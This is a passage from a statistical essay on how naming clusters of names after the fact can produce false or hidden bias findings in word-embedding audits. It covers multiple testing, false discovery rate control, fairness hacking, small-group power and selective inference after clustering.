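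The team used race and sex only to measure these gaps. A poor label could have led them to misjudge how well the penalty worked, but it would not have changed the classifier. A UBE audit has no classifier that would be unaffected by a poor label, and people remember and repeat the sentence that names the group.

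## How late naming produces findings that are not there

Late naming can turn a valid statistical result into a false claim about a group of people in three ways. An auditor can try one demographic attribute after another until something fits. An auditor can select the findings about one group and assume that the full list's error rate still applies to them. Or an auditor can choose a group's name based on the associated words and then treat the same words as confirmation of that name. In each case the p-values remain correct for the clusters, so rechecking the statistics would not reveal the error.

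### Trying one attribute after another

Suppose an auditor notices that some clusters lie closer to crime words than others and wants to know why. For each attribute in the available records, the auditor tests at the 5% level whether the clusters' figures rise or fall with their crime scores. If none of the attributes has anything to do with crime words, each test still has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that m independent tests all avoid one is 0.95^m, so the chance of at least one false positive is

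1 − 0.95^m

This is 23% for 5 attributes, 64% for 20 and 95% for 60.

An auditor reaches such numbers quickly, because a group name can combine attributes. Two sexes, two age groups (older and younger) and four racial categories give 8 simple names, 20 pairs such as "white women" and 16 triples such as "older white women", for a total of 44. One more attribute with two values, such as being born in the country or abroad, raises the total to 134. These names overlap, so the tests are not independent and the formula overstates the risk, which still grows with every name the auditor is willing to consider.

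Most people who name a cluster look through the table for a figure that stands out instead of running a test. With twelve clusters, the chance that a randomly chosen one has the highest or lowest figure on a given attribute is one in six. The chance that it is highest or lowest on at least one of six independent attributes is 1 − (5/6)^6, or 67%. In a table of random figures, about eight of the twelve clusters would therefore stand out on at least one attribute.

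In the w2v table from Swinger and colleagues, seven of the twelve clusters have the highest or lowest value on at least one of the six demographic figures. F1 and F2 tie for the highest female share, and F12 has the lowest. F2 also has the earliest mean birth year, F3 the highest Black share, F6 the highest Asian share and F8 the highest Hispanic share. F5 has the latest mean birth year and the highest White share. Seven is slightly fewer than chance would give, partly because the six figures depend on each other. The racial percentages have to add up to about 100, and F5 has an extreme value on five of the six figures. So being the "most Black" or the "oldest" of twelve clusters is not by itself evidence that race or age sets a cluster apart.

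Dealing the 6,340 names at random into twelve equal clusters would typically produce a highest Black share of no more than about 14%, compared with 12% for the whole list. F3's Black share of 48% and F8's Hispanic share of 70% are far beyond what chance would produce, so these clusters do differ by race. That does not show that race explains the words tied to them, and the auditor has only twelve clusters with which to test that.

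A large search may yield few significant differences, and fewer still after correction for multiple testing. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025) told four language models to answer exam questions as, for example, a woman, a Hispanic person or a refugee. They compared ten pairs of these personas on 100 questions in each of 18 subjects, for a total of 10 × 4 × 18 = 720 tests. Five differences were significant, and two remained significant after a Bonferroni correction.

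With a 5% threshold, 720 tests should produce about 36 false positives, so five is surprisingly few. The likely reason is that the models mostly gave the same answers whatever the persona. The study used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that one persona gets right and the other gets wrong. In the exact version of this test, five such questions cannot give a p-value below 0.0625, even if all five favour the same persona. Many of the 720 tests probably could not have reached significance.

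In one of the results marked as significant, Claude 3.5 Haiku got 37% of the college medicine questions right as a "migrant", 31% as an "expatriate" and 30% as a "refugee". Sorokovikova and colleagues sensibly conclude that the few differences have no consistent direction, but someone looking for a story could have reported that the model associates migrants with being better doctors. Their correction for multiple comparisons was also fairly mild, since they multiplied each p-value by the number of pairs of the same type (one for sex, six for ethnicity and three for migrants), not by 720.

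The same team got a very different result when it asked models what salary a person should request in a job negotiation. Of 400 comparisons between personas, 111 were significant, when chance would produce about 20. Any reader of an audit can quickly check its results against chance in this way. The check indicates whether some of the differences are real, but not which ones.

### Why the best match looks too strong

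A search also exaggerates the size of the association it selects. Every measured association is a true value plus a chance error. The attribute that ranks first of sixty probably does so partly because its error raised its measured value, so on average that value will be larger than the true one.

With only twelve clusters, the exaggeration is large. The table extends the crime-score example. Its last column gives the median size of the strongest correlation an auditor would find if no attribute were related to the scores. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. The calculation assumes that the attributes are independent and their values are normally distributed.

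| Attributes tried | Chance of at least one false positive | Strongest correlation found by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.22 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.46 |
| 20 | 64% | 0.61 |
| 60 | 95% | 0.70 |

An auditor who tried sixty attributes and reported only the strongest correlation would typically report 0.70 when the true correlation is zero. Most readers would consider 0.70 a strong relationship.

Audits that compare a model's accuracy across groups have the same problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six measures of how unequally a model performs, such as the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups. In a simulation, they divided 5,000 people evenly into between 5 and 150 groups. All six measures overstated the true differences, even when the model was equally accurate for everyone.

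Suppose a model is right 90% of the time for every group. With five groups of 1,000 people, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 2 percentage points between the best and worst measured accuracy. With 100 groups of 50 people, the gap will be about 20 points. Most of the increase comes from the groups being smaller, which makes their measured accuracy vary more by chance. But even if group size stayed the same, going from five groups to 100 would roughly double the gap.

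This matters for late naming because it biases the choice between attributes. Lum and colleagues give the example of a model audited by users' age, with 15 groups, and by their language, with 40. If the model's performance varies equally by age and by language, and the groups within each are equal in size, the measures will still tend to show more inequality by language. An auditor who looks at several attributes and reports the one with the largest gap will therefore tend to report finely divided attributes, such as country of origin, over attributes with few groups, such as sex.

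Lum and colleagues also trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Their test data contained eight age groups, the smallest with only about 15 people. By the usual calculation, the model's ability to recognise high earners differed significantly by age and by race. After they subtracted the variation that sampling alone would produce, the differences were no longer statistically significant.

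Another way to handle the problem is to measure how large the gap would be by chance. In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) studied how often language models refuse requests that would shift power from one party to another, and whether the language of the request matters. They sent the same requests in eight languages. In every model, some language has the highest refusal rate and another the lowest, so a gap between the two doesn't by itself show that language affects refusals. To estimate the gap expected by chance, they randomly shuffled each request's eight outcomes among the languages and recalculated the gap. They repeated this 2,000 times and subtracted the average shuffled gap from the observed one.

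The bias survived the comparison with shuffling. Depending on the type of request, the odds ratio between the most and least refused languages was 1.48 to 1.99 times what shuffling produced. But the language that ranked last varied from model to model, and any two models' rankings barely agreed. An auditor who tested only one model could have found a real difference in how it treated, say, Hindi speakers, and wrongly concluded that the difference held for models in general.

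Martorell and colleagues make a similar adjustment when they compare two versions of a request. They measure bias as the difference between the number of changes towards refusal and the number away from it, divided by the total number of changes. Chance alone can produce a larger bias when fewer requests change. If only four change, a split of three to one gives a bias of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and chance gives 0.375 on average.

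### Reporting the findings for one group

About 12 of UBE's 235 significant associations in w2v can be expected to be false. But after naming the clusters, an auditor will usually report only one group's associations, and the 5% error rate does not carry over to this shorter list.

In UBE's results for w2v, a cell counted as significant if its p-value was at most 0.0153. In a cluster with no real associations, each of the 64 cells still has a 1.53% chance of passing, so about one will pass on average. If the cells are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. Every association reported for this cluster is false, even though the error rate for the full table is still below 5%. If the auditor had chosen the cluster in advance and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to its 64 cells alone, the chance of reporting any association would have been 5%.

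The threshold is this lenient because the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure raises it as the number of small p-values in the whole table grows, including those from other clusters. In GloVe, with 442 significant associations, the threshold was 0.0288. At that threshold, the same empty cluster would have nearly two false findings on average and an 85% chance of at least one. A strong, real bias concerning one group therefore makes false findings about another group more likely.

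The problem is worse when one name covers several clusters. Suppose an auditor gives three clusters the same name, and their 192 cells contain one real association. The other 191 cells will produce about three false ones, so the auditor's report on this group will list about four associations, three of them false. The remaining 231 associations in the table contain at most nine false ones, or 4%, so the overall rate of false associations holds.

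Statisticians have known since at least 2001 that researchers can "cheat with FDR", intentionally or not, as Xu, Solari and colleagues (2025) note in *Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control*. They explain that the usual guarantee doesn't allow researchers to change the list of findings after the procedure has produced it. For the versions of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure they analyse, the guarantee covers the full list but no shorter one, unless every hypothesis in the study passes.

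Xu and colleagues give an example from brain imaging that closely resembles a UBE audit. Researchers test thousands of small cubes of brain tissue for activity, and the significant cubes form clusters that correspond to areas of the brain. The paper calls an error rate for all the cubes "not very informative" in this case, because researchers interpret the areas rather than the full set of cubes. Readers of a bias audit likewise interpret groups of people rather than a table of 768 cells.

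Stricter guarantees for the full list can have the same gap. *Multiple testing* (2026) discusses procedures that limit the share of false findings with a stated confidence, for example to at most 20% with 90% confidence. If such a procedure reports 15 findings, we can be 90% confident that at most three are false. A researcher who then becomes interested in three of the findings has no specific guarantee about those three, since they could all be false.

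Shortening the list of findings can also raise the share that are false. Katsevich, Sabatti and Bogomolov (2018), in *Filtering the rejection set while preserving false discovery rate control*, studied findings that range from general to specific, such as a link between a gene and a broad class of diseases or one disease in that class. Researchers often drop the general finding when a more specific one has also passed, because the general one seems redundant. In a small example, this raises the share of false findings from one in six to one in three, because the specific findings are more often false. An auditor who drops a finding about women and keeps the more striking one about young Black women is filtering in the same way.

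A limit on the family-wise error rate doesn't have this weakness. Katsevich and colleagues point out that if the full list has a 95% chance of containing no false finding, any part of it has at least the same chance. But UBE can't get this protection from a Bonferroni correction, because it runs too few rotations.

An auditor can select by topic as well as by group. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) asked three language models for advice in Spanish on nine topics and varied the user's name. The Chilean names signalled gender and, in part of the study, high or low social status. Overall, the effects were small and mostly not significant, so the paper concentrates on employment advice, where they were largest. On that topic, GPT-4o mini's tone was about half a standard deviation more positive towards users with high-status names. Another model was more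 positive towards users with low-status names, and the third showed no significant difference.

Nine topics, three models and two characteristics make 54 comparisons for each measure of the text. If names made no difference, we would expect about three of the 54 to be significant at the 5% level and only 0.05 at the 0.1% level. The difference in tone passed the stricter level, so the choice of topic does not easily explain it. Weaker results for the same model, such as more cautious wording for low-status users, passed only the 5% level and could easily be among the three expected by chance. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not correct for multiple comparisons across topics, models and measures together, and they call the pattern across topics descriptive.

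### Letting the words choose the name

An auditor who has seen the words tied to a cluster cannot easily ignore them when naming it. This is a double use of data, because the auditor uses the same words to form a hypothesis about the group and then to support it.

Even random words would often seem to fit some group. Suppose any given group has a 10% chance of having a stereotype that fits three random words. The figure is invented, but it doesn't seem excessive. If an auditor has 20 groups in mind, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%. A w2v cluster has about 20 significant associations on average. If all of them were random, a group named in advance would fit about two. The best-fitting of the auditor's 20 groups would usually fit four or five, enough for a convincing paragraph in a report. Swinger and colleagues likewise remark that somebody could justify associating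 the colour red with almost any group after the fact.

They do not entirely avoid it themselves. They had no data on religion, but they write that some of the associated words are religious, "suggesting religious biases as well". One of UBE's word categories consists of religious words, so every cluster with a significant cell in that row must receive religious words, as seven of the twelve w2v clusters do. F2, the cluster around Janice and Jeanette, receives "parish", "church" and "pastoral", and F4, around Mia and Keva, receives "goddess", "celestial" and "mystical". An auditor might well call F2 Christian, but nobody would name F4 after a religion. These associations are significant, but they don't establish the religion of people with these names.

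Agreement across several rows is better evidence. F9, the cluster around Yael and Moses, is tied to "kosher" among the food words, "synagogues" among places, "rabbis" among religious words, "intifada" among political words and "shekels" among currencies. All five matches would be unlikely if these names were not largely Israeli or Jewish.

Still, the rows are not independent evidence. In w2v, "hostess" is closer to "volleyball" than to "cornerback" (a position in American football), while the reverse is true of "cab driver". Swinger and colleagues checked 2,713 such comparisons between significant word sets from two topics and two clusters. In 99% of them, words from the same cluster were more strongly associated with each other than words from different clusters. They present this as evidence that removing names from data will not remove bias. It also means that a group name that fits a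 cluster's words on one topic will often fit its words on the next, so ten matching rows are much weaker evidence than ten independent findings.

If an auditor labels a cluster of names "Jewish" only because the words associated with it include "kosher", "rabbis" and "synagogues", then the statement that the embedding associates Jewish names with synagogues follows from the choice of label. It is a finding only if something other than those words identifies the names as Jewish.

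### What the crowd study tested

Swinger and colleagues designed their study of crowd workers partly to prevent this kind of after-the-fact reasoning. Workers saw all the significant sets of three words from one row of the table, along with the corresponding clusters, each represented by five names, and matched the words to the clusters. If they had instead seen one group and three words and been asked whether this was a stereotype, they might have looked for reasons to say yes. Workers answered according to society's stereotypes, not their own beliefs, and received a bonus if they agreed with most of the others. At least 18 people worked on each row, and the study covered the twelve highest-scoring rows for each of the three embeddings.

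The workers chose from 8.1 clusters on average, so random guessing would agree with the algorithm about 12% of the time. Their most common choice agreed with it 65% of the time. The rate was 80% for fastText, 72% for w2v and 48% for GloVe. For "registered nurse", "homemaker" and "chairwoman", for instance, the workers most often chose the cluster around Janice and Jeanette out of eight, as the algorithm had.

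This is good evidence that many of the associations are more than noise. The workers could not see the algorithm's answer, and three random words would have matched it only about one time in eight. An association that passed the test is therefore less likely to be a false discovery than one that failed.

The 65% is not an estimate of how many associations are true, though. The most common choice among eight may not be what most workers chose, and the bonus rewarded them for guessing what others would say. Also, only the 37% who passed the name-recognition test could take part, which excluded those who do not connect these names with particular groups.

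An association can be real even when workers disagree with it, because an embedding can contain patterns that no common stereotype describes or that American workers don't know about. GloVe has by far the largest number of significant associations and the lowest agreement, which could mean that it contains more false findings or just more unfamiliar ones. Workers can also agree with an association for reasons that have little to do with prejudice. They only need to know something about India to connect "rupees" and "lakhs" (an Indian unit of one hundred thousand) with Kamal and Rohan.

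Most importantly, the study did not test demographic labels. The workers matched "aggravated robbery" to the five most central names in F11, such as Dashaun and Jamell, without having to say whether they thought of these people as Black, male, young or poor. Their answers support a link between the crime words and those five names but cannot show how to describe the cluster's other 393 names.

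## How late naming hides findings that are there

A false finding appears in the audit's results, where somebody can check it, but a real association hidden by late naming does not. Readers usually take the absence of a finding as good news. Swinger and colleagues encourage this, writing that if UBE finds no biases in an embedding, this is "evidence for lack of bias". It is some evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the audit was to find a bias if there was one, and late naming can greatly reduce that probability. Most of the ways it does so leave traces in the audit's own figures.

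### Mixed clusters dilute an association

Suppose that the closeness of a name to a set of crime words rises in a straight line with the share of its bearers who are Black. Let g be the gap between names that only Black people have and names that no Black people have. Two clusters with Black shares p1 and p2 then differ on average by

(p1 − p2) × g

F11, the cluster around Dashaun and Jamell, is 32% Black, and the full list of names is 12% Black. An auditor who compares the two therefore measures only a fifth of the true gap, g. If g were 0.10 on the cosine scale, the auditor would measure 0.02.

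Finding an effect a fifth as large takes 25 times as many names, because the chance error in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of names. In GloVe, where the clusters range from 1% to 15% Black, even the two most different clusters would differ by only 14% of the gap.

A lenient naming rule dilutes the association further. If the auditor labels only F3 and F11 Black, that group is 42% Black and the other names are 6% Black, so 37% of the gap remains. Under a rule that requires twice the Black share in the mortgage data, the auditor also labels F4 and F10 Black, although each is only 10% Black. The larger group is 27% Black and the other names are 5% Black, so 22% of the gap remains. UBE found no significant associations for F10, so an auditor who labeled it Black could cite it as a sign that the embedding treats Black names neutrally.

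The straight line is a simplification, because writers may treat "Dashaun" as a clear signal of race even if many men with that name are white, and then F11 would show more than a fifth of the gap. The formula also assumes that the clusters are otherwise alike, but F11 is 95% male. Dividing the measured difference by p1 − p2 gives a rough estimate of the full gap, but for F11 this also multiplies the error by five. At the least, an auditor should print the group's share next to every null result, so that readers can see when it is low.

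### Opposite associations cancel

An auditor who gives F3 and F11 the single name "Black" combines 697 names, mostly women's, with 398 names, mostly men's. Suppose that F3's names score 0.04 above average for closeness to housework words and F11's names score 0.07 below (both figures are invented). The average for the combined group is

(697 × 0.04 − 398 × 0.07) / 1,095 = 0.00

The audit would report no association between Black names and housework, although the two clusters have opposite associations. The problem would be visible in the spread of the scores. If the standard deviation within each cluster is 0.05, it is about 0.07 in the combined group. Calculating the result for each cluster before merging them avoids the problem.

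Auditors often merge groups because each has few members. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, examined 7,166 decisions by their own company's software, which reviews requests for health insurance cover. They divided patients into "White" and "Non-white" and found only a small difference in error rates. This comparison could have given the same result even if the software made more errors for Black patients and fewer for Asian patients.

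Studying each demographic attribute separately can hide an association in the same way. *WordBias* (Ghai, Hoque and Mueller, 2021) presents a tool for exploring associations with intersectional groups such as Black Muslim men. The tool scores every word for race, religion and gender separately, and counts it as associated with the combination only if it scores highly on all three. This finds associations that the separate groups share. But suppose a word is unusually close to the names of Black women and white men, and unusually far, by the same amount, from those of Black men and white women. If the four groups are the same size, the word's average association is zero for women, men, Black people and white people, and the tool would miss it. UBE can find such a word if the clusters separate the four groups, but the auditor loses that advantage by naming the clusters for race or sex alone.

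### Groups that never receive a name

When the records lack an attribute, the typical sign is a cluster with many related words but unremarkable demographic figures. F9, the cluster around Yael and Moses, is an example. Auditors who copy their attributes from earlier studies will tend to repeat those studies' omissions. Ghai and colleagues cite a count in which 93% of the literature on bias in word embeddings covers gender and 54% covers race. They built their tool so that users can add neglected attributes.

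Some groups don't form a cluster that can be named. Swinger and colleagues acknowledge that UBE may miss biases against small minorities and groups whose names are not distinctive, and they doubt how well it captures bias against non-binary people. Yet terms for transgender people appeared among the significant associations. The embedding therefore contained associations with a group that none of the audit's demographic figures could have identified.

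Too few clusters can also leave a group without a name. F9 has only 125 names. If k-means had merged it with the 396 names in F7, F9's names would make up 24% of the new cluster, and associations specific to them would shrink to about a quarter of their strength. Something similar seems to have happened in the version of w2v that an earlier team processed to reduce gender bias. One cluster there is associated with the food words "kosher", "vodka" and "bagel" and the currencies "shekels", "rubles" and "kronor", so it probably mixes Israeli names with Eastern European ones. When the words in one cell point to several countries, the auditor should try more clusters.

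An audit that checks the wrong features may miss a disparity without giving any warning. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit of medical risk models on synthetic patients, so they knew which disparities existed and why. One step checks whether the model causes a disparity by relying on features that stand in for membership of a disadvantaged group. With the right features, this step classified all 144 test cases correctly. In another 48 cases, the model caused a disparity but the team gave the audit unrelated features. The audit reported no material disparity in 36 of these cases and attributed the disparity in the other 12 to errors in the recorded outcomes.

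### A longer list of attributes weakens every test

Suppose an association is real and its test statistic z would average 3 over many repeated audits. Significance at the 5% level requires a z of at least 1.96, so a single test detects the association 85% of the time. The Bonferroni correction raises this threshold with each attribute the auditor tests.

| Attributes tested | z required | Chance of detecting the association |
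|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 85% |
| 5 | 2.58 | 66% |
| 20 | 3.02 | 49% |
| 100 | 3.48 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 15% |

The correction becomes stricter with each added test, even if there was no reason to run it. An auditor who doesn't want to report an association with race can therefore add month of birth, region of birth and the length of the name to the list. Each addition makes the audit look more thorough but the racial association harder to detect. Late naming makes this easy because the auditor can see the p-value before choosing how many attributes to add. For example, a p-value of 0.003 is significant with 16 attributes on the list but not with 17.

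The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does little to prevent missed findings. If race is the only real finding, its p-value will usually have to meet the threshold for the smallest p-value, which is 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the same as Bonferroni's.

Readers should be suspicious when a small uncorrected p-value tops a long list of attributes that nobody had reason to suspect. They can see this only if the auditor publishes the full list with its uncorrected p-values. But a reader who then removes the irrelevant attributes to make the finding significant is also choosing the tests after seeing the results, so the list needs to be fixed in advance.

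### Fairness hacking

*Fairness Hacking* (Meding and Hagendorff, 2023) describes similar manipulation in audits of models that make predictions or decisions. The name comes from p-hacking, the practice of trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. A company auditing its own product may instead want a non-significant result.

There are two kinds of fairness hacking. In intra-metric fairness hacking, the auditor keeps one measure of fairness, such as the difference in error rates between groups, and adds or removes attributes. In inter-metric fairness hacking, the auditor keeps the same attributes and looks for a measure that gives the desired answer.

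To demonstrate the first kind, Meding and Hagendorff simulated 100 people with 1,000 random yes-or-no attributes and an algorithm that was right 75% of the time for everyone, so any difference between groups was due to chance. Even so, two imaginary loan applicants, Alice and Bob, could each find an attribute by which the algorithm seemed biased against their own group, and an outsider could point to other attributes that showed no difference. With about 50 people in each group, the largest of the 1,000 differences in error rate would be around 30 percentage points. Confidence intervals corrected for the number of attributes remove nearly all of these false alarms.

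Meding and Hagendorff then used real data from the US Medical Expenditure Panel Survey to train a model that predicts how heavily patients use health care. The model was right 86.4% of the time. They compared its results across 134 yes-or-no attributes, and the table gives the racial differences in percentage points. Equal opportunity compares how often the model correctly identifies actual heavy users, and statistical parity compares how often it predicts heavy use. A difference is significant if its interval excludes zero. The last column is calculated from the intervals.

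| Measure | Difference | 95% interval | Interval corrected for 134 attributes | Attributes it could survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 12.1 | 0.3 to 23.8 | −9.3 to 33.4 | 1 |
| Error rate | 6.4 | 2.7 to 10.1 | −0.4 to 13.1 | about 70 |
| Statistical parity | 8.4 | 5.0 to 11.8 | 2.2 to 14.6 | tens of thousands |

(The text of the paper names the error rate as the difference that remains significant, but by its own figures it is statistical parity.)

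The correction guards against false claims of bias, as Meding and Hagendorff intend, but the same figures show how it can be used to hide a bias. The largest difference, in equal opportunity, is also the least precisely measured, and testing one more attribute would make it non-significant. No realistic number of attributes could hide the difference in statistical parity. Adding attributes therefore hides a difference most easily when it is measured imprecisely, as differences for small groups usually are.

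For the second kind of fairness hacking, the researchers simulated two groups and compared them on a range of measures. When the algorithm was equally accurate for both groups, none of the differences was significant. They then made it 70 percentage points more accurate for one group. Several measures revealed the bias, but statistical parity, average odds and base rates did not.

Such a large bias can go undetected. Suppose half the applicants in each group deserve a loan, and the algorithm is right 95% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for the other, for deserving and undeserving applicants alike. It approves half of each group, so statistical parity is perfect. Average odds is the mean of the difference in approval rates among deserving applicants (+70 points) and the difference among undeserving applicants (−70 points), which is zero. Base rates are the share of each group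 that deserves a loan, which does not depend on the algorithm, so they do not reveal the bias either.

In the medical survey, four of twelve measures pointed to a bias against white people and eight to a bias against Black people. An auditor could therefore choose to report a bias against either group, although the count includes differences regardless of their statistical significance.

Meding and Hagendorff do not show how often fairness hacking happens. Their best-known example is the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica and the tool's developer used different measures and reached opposite conclusions, but Meding and Hagendorff concede that they cannot accuse either of deliberate fairness hacking. They also did not study embeddings. In a UBE audit, changing the naming rule has much the same effect as changing the measure,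 because the rule determines whether F11 counts as a cluster of white or Black men.

### What a verdict of "less biased" rests on

An auditor can also hide an association unintentionally, for example when comparing two embeddings whose clusters differ. Swinger and colleagues ran UBE on the original w2v and on the version processed to reduce gender bias, using the same 6,340 names. The figures below come from their cluster tables and, for the second row, from the twelve highest-scoring rows of each UBE table.

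| | Original w2v | "Debiased" w2v |
|---|---|---|
| Names in clusters that are at least 90% one sex | 37% | 16% |
| Significant cells in those clusters | 29 of 48 | 2 of 24 |
| Female share of the "aggravated robbery" cluster | 5% | 49% |
| Black share of the "aggravated robbery" cluster | 32% | 49% |

Names still cluster by gender in the processed version. Its most female cluster, around Denise and Audrey, is 99% female, and its most male cluster, around Brian and Ernie, is 5% female. But the most male cluster has no significant associations, and the most female one has only two in these rows, including "registered nurse" and "nurse practitioner".

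Dilution cannot explain this change, because the two clusters differ by 94 percentage points in their female share, as the most extreme clusters did before. The processing probably weakened the gender associations of these names. However, the two clusters are 89% and 87% White. Many of the names that k-means had split between F3 and F11 are now in one cluster, where opposite associations for women and men would cancel. The audit therefore cannot show whether gender stereotypes about Black people became weaker.

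Some associations also moved. In the original, UBE ties "homemaker" to a cluster that is 98% female. In the processed version, UBE ties it to a cluster that is 80% female, with a mean birth year of 1969. An auditor who looked only at the nearly all-female clusters would think the association had disappeared.

The audit shows no sign of improvement for race. The terms for robbery and assault remain, and the same cluster is also associated with "jailer" and "rapper". So "less biased" fairly describes the gender associations of some mostly white names, but the audit does not support applying it to the whole embedding. Swinger and colleagues do not make that claim. They report fewer associations only for the clusters most divided by gender and call the embedding "supposedly debiased". They give no total number of significant associations to compare with the 235 in the original, so readers cannot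 tell whether the total fell.

### Groups too small for a verdict

A group can be so small that a test cannot detect even the most extreme bias against it. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates these limits for decisions such as loan refusals. If a lender refuses 30% of all applicants, the difference for a group of ten is significant at the 5% level only if the lender refuses at least six of them. If it refuses half of all applicants, the threshold rises to nine.

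If the lender refuses 90% of applicants, a group whose members are all refused needs at least 35 members for a two-sided test at the 5% level to detect the difference. A lender who treated the group like everyone else would still refuse all 35 with a probability of 0.9^35, or 2.5%, which is the most the test allows in one direction.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) measures how detection improves with group size. In its simulations, a model recognised 85% of the positive cases in a large reference group and only 70% in some smaller groups. The test detected this difference in about 9% of runs when the smaller group had five positive cases, and in about 95% when it had 120. In a related experiment, the test flagged 11% of groups that had a real difference and about six positive cases each, and 7% of groups that had no difference. At that size, an auditor can conclude almost nothing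 from a non-significant result.

Real data can be just as uninformative. On a standard set of 1,000 German credit records, an audit of about 31 subgroups found an average of 0.3 significant differences in equal opportunity. Training used half the records, leaving only 500 for the audit, so this result is weak evidence that the model treats the subgroups equally.

Roy and colleagues show how an auditor can report the limit for each attribute. They calculate the smallest difference that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time:

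smallest detectable difference = 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here n is the number of positive cases in the smallest group, and p is a reference rate, which Roy and colleagues set at 30%. In their synthetic data, the smallest age group had about 30 positive cases, so the limit was 0.33. The measured difference by age averaged 0.11 and was not significant for any of the 16 simulated diseases. Roy and colleagues rightly do not conclude that the models treated all ages equally.

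The size of a difference alone is a poor guide to whether a test will find it. The difference by race averaged 0.27 and was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases, while the smaller difference by food security, 0.19, was significant for all 16. Race had five groups, the smallest with about nine positive cases, whereas food security had two groups with at least 123 each. The calculated limit is only approximate, since differences by neighbourhood deprivation averaged 0.54, below their limit of 0.67, and were still significant for all 16 diseases.

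The choice of test can also hide real differences. In simulations for *FairTree* (2026), a method for finding groups for which a model performs worse, a permutation test had almost no chance of detecting moderate differences that a second test often found. The WEAT also uses a permutation test. It may not be equally weak, but auditors should check what differences it could have detected before they interpret a null result.

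In an audit of names, small numbers and dilution compound each other. Suppose an auditor compares the average score of n names in a cluster with that of a much longer list. If s is the standard deviation of the individual scores, the smallest true gap between the groups that the auditor would detect 80% of the time is roughly

2.8 × s / (√n × (p1 − p2))

For F11, with 398 names and a Black share 20 points above the average, the smallest detectable racial gap is 0.7 standard deviations. A similar calculation for the most and least Black clusters in GloVe gives 1.6, so the comparison could easily miss even a very large racial gap. These figures assume independent names and a single test, and correcting for multiple tests would increase them.

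Selvaraj and colleagues provide a good model for reporting such results. They treated a difference in error rates of less than 5 percentage points as too small to matter in practice, and calculated a 95% confidence interval for each difference. If the whole interval lay within 5 points of zero, they reported no meaningful difference. If it lay entirely outside that range, they would have reported a disparity. In all other cases, they called the result inconclusive. They reported the result for race as inconclusive, although a company auditing its own product had reason to prefer a clean result. An embedding audit could use the same three categories, but the auditor would first have to justify how large a difference in cosine similarity matters.

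*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* likewise advises auditors to treat a small group without a significant result as unresolved. They can collect more data, combine groups (at the risk that opposite effects cancel out) or examine how the system makes its decisions. Auditors of names often can't collect more data. If an embedding contains only 125 names from a group, the auditor cannot add more and may have to leave the question open.

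## Testing a named association so that the error rate holds

Suppose an auditor has clustered a list of names and wants to show that two clusters differ. Testing whether their vectors differ is circular, because k-means used those vectors to separate the names. So is testing anything calculated from the vectors, including how close the names lie to "robbery" or "hostess". UBE's random rotations avoid this problem because they keep each cluster together. Comparing two UBE clusters with an ordinary WEAT does not, because the WEAT reassigns the names to new groups that no algorithm has separated.

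Comparing the clusters' demographic records is not circular, because k-means did not use those records to form the clusters. But if the auditor reports the attribute that fits best out of many, the comparison is selective, and a test of that attribute has to account for the others.

### Why an ordinary test fails after clustering

In *Post-clustering difference testing*, Hivert, Agniel and colleagues (2022) drew 200 numbers from a single normal distribution, let an algorithm divide them into two clusters and compared the clusters with a t-test. Since all the numbers came from the same distribution, the p-values from 2,000 repetitions should have been spread evenly between 0 and 1. They were too small because the clustering had already separated high numbers from low ones. If the algorithm cuts the numbers at their average, the upper half averages about 0.8 standard deviations above it and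 the lower half about 0.8 below. With 100 numbers in each half, the difference between the two averages is about 19 times its standard error.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2022), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, did the same with 100 random points on a plane. They used hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, until three clusters remained. They then tested a random pair for a difference in averages. Over 2,000 data sets of pure noise, the test produced false positives far more often than it should. Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, found the same with k-means.

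K-means tends to cut a round cloud of points into three pie slices whose averages lie about 1.8 standard deviations apart. That distance is normal after clustering, but for two groups of 33 points chosen in advance, its probability would be about 2 in a trillion.

Gao and colleagues tried clustering half the points and running the test on the other half, but this failed too. Before they could test the second half, they had to assign its points to clusters, and they gave each point the cluster most common among its three nearest neighbours in the first half. This put points on the left in the left-hand cluster and points on the right in the right-hand one, so the two groups differed in position by construction, just as they had in the first half.

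### Comparing only data sets that give the same clusters

An ordinary p-value compares the observed distance between two clusters with the distances that would occur in all random data sets. Gao and colleagues correct the test with a selective p-value, which limits the comparison to data sets in which the algorithm would have returned the same two clusters.

To calculate it, they move the two clusters towards each other or apart along the line between their averages, leave everything else in place, and determine at which distances the algorithm still finds the same clusters. In one of their examples the observed distance was 4, and the clusters survived at any distance of at least 2.8. For points on a plane with a single cut-off of this kind, the p-value is

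p = exp(−(d² − m²) / (2c²))

where d is the observed distance, m the smallest distance at which the clusters survive, and c² = σ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) for clusters of n₁ and n₂ points whose coordinates have variance σ². Take two of the pie slices, with 33 points each, σ = 1 and d = 1.8. Setting m to zero gives the ordinary p-value of about 2 in a trillion. If the clusters would break up at any distance below 1.75 (an invented figure), the selective p-value is 0.23, which is unremarkable.

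For k-means, the set of data sets that give the same clusters is hard to describe, because the algorithm can reach the same result through many sequences of assignments. Chen and Witten therefore use only data sets in which k-means makes the same assignments at every step. The error rate still holds, but the test detects fewer real differences because it compares the data with a smaller set.

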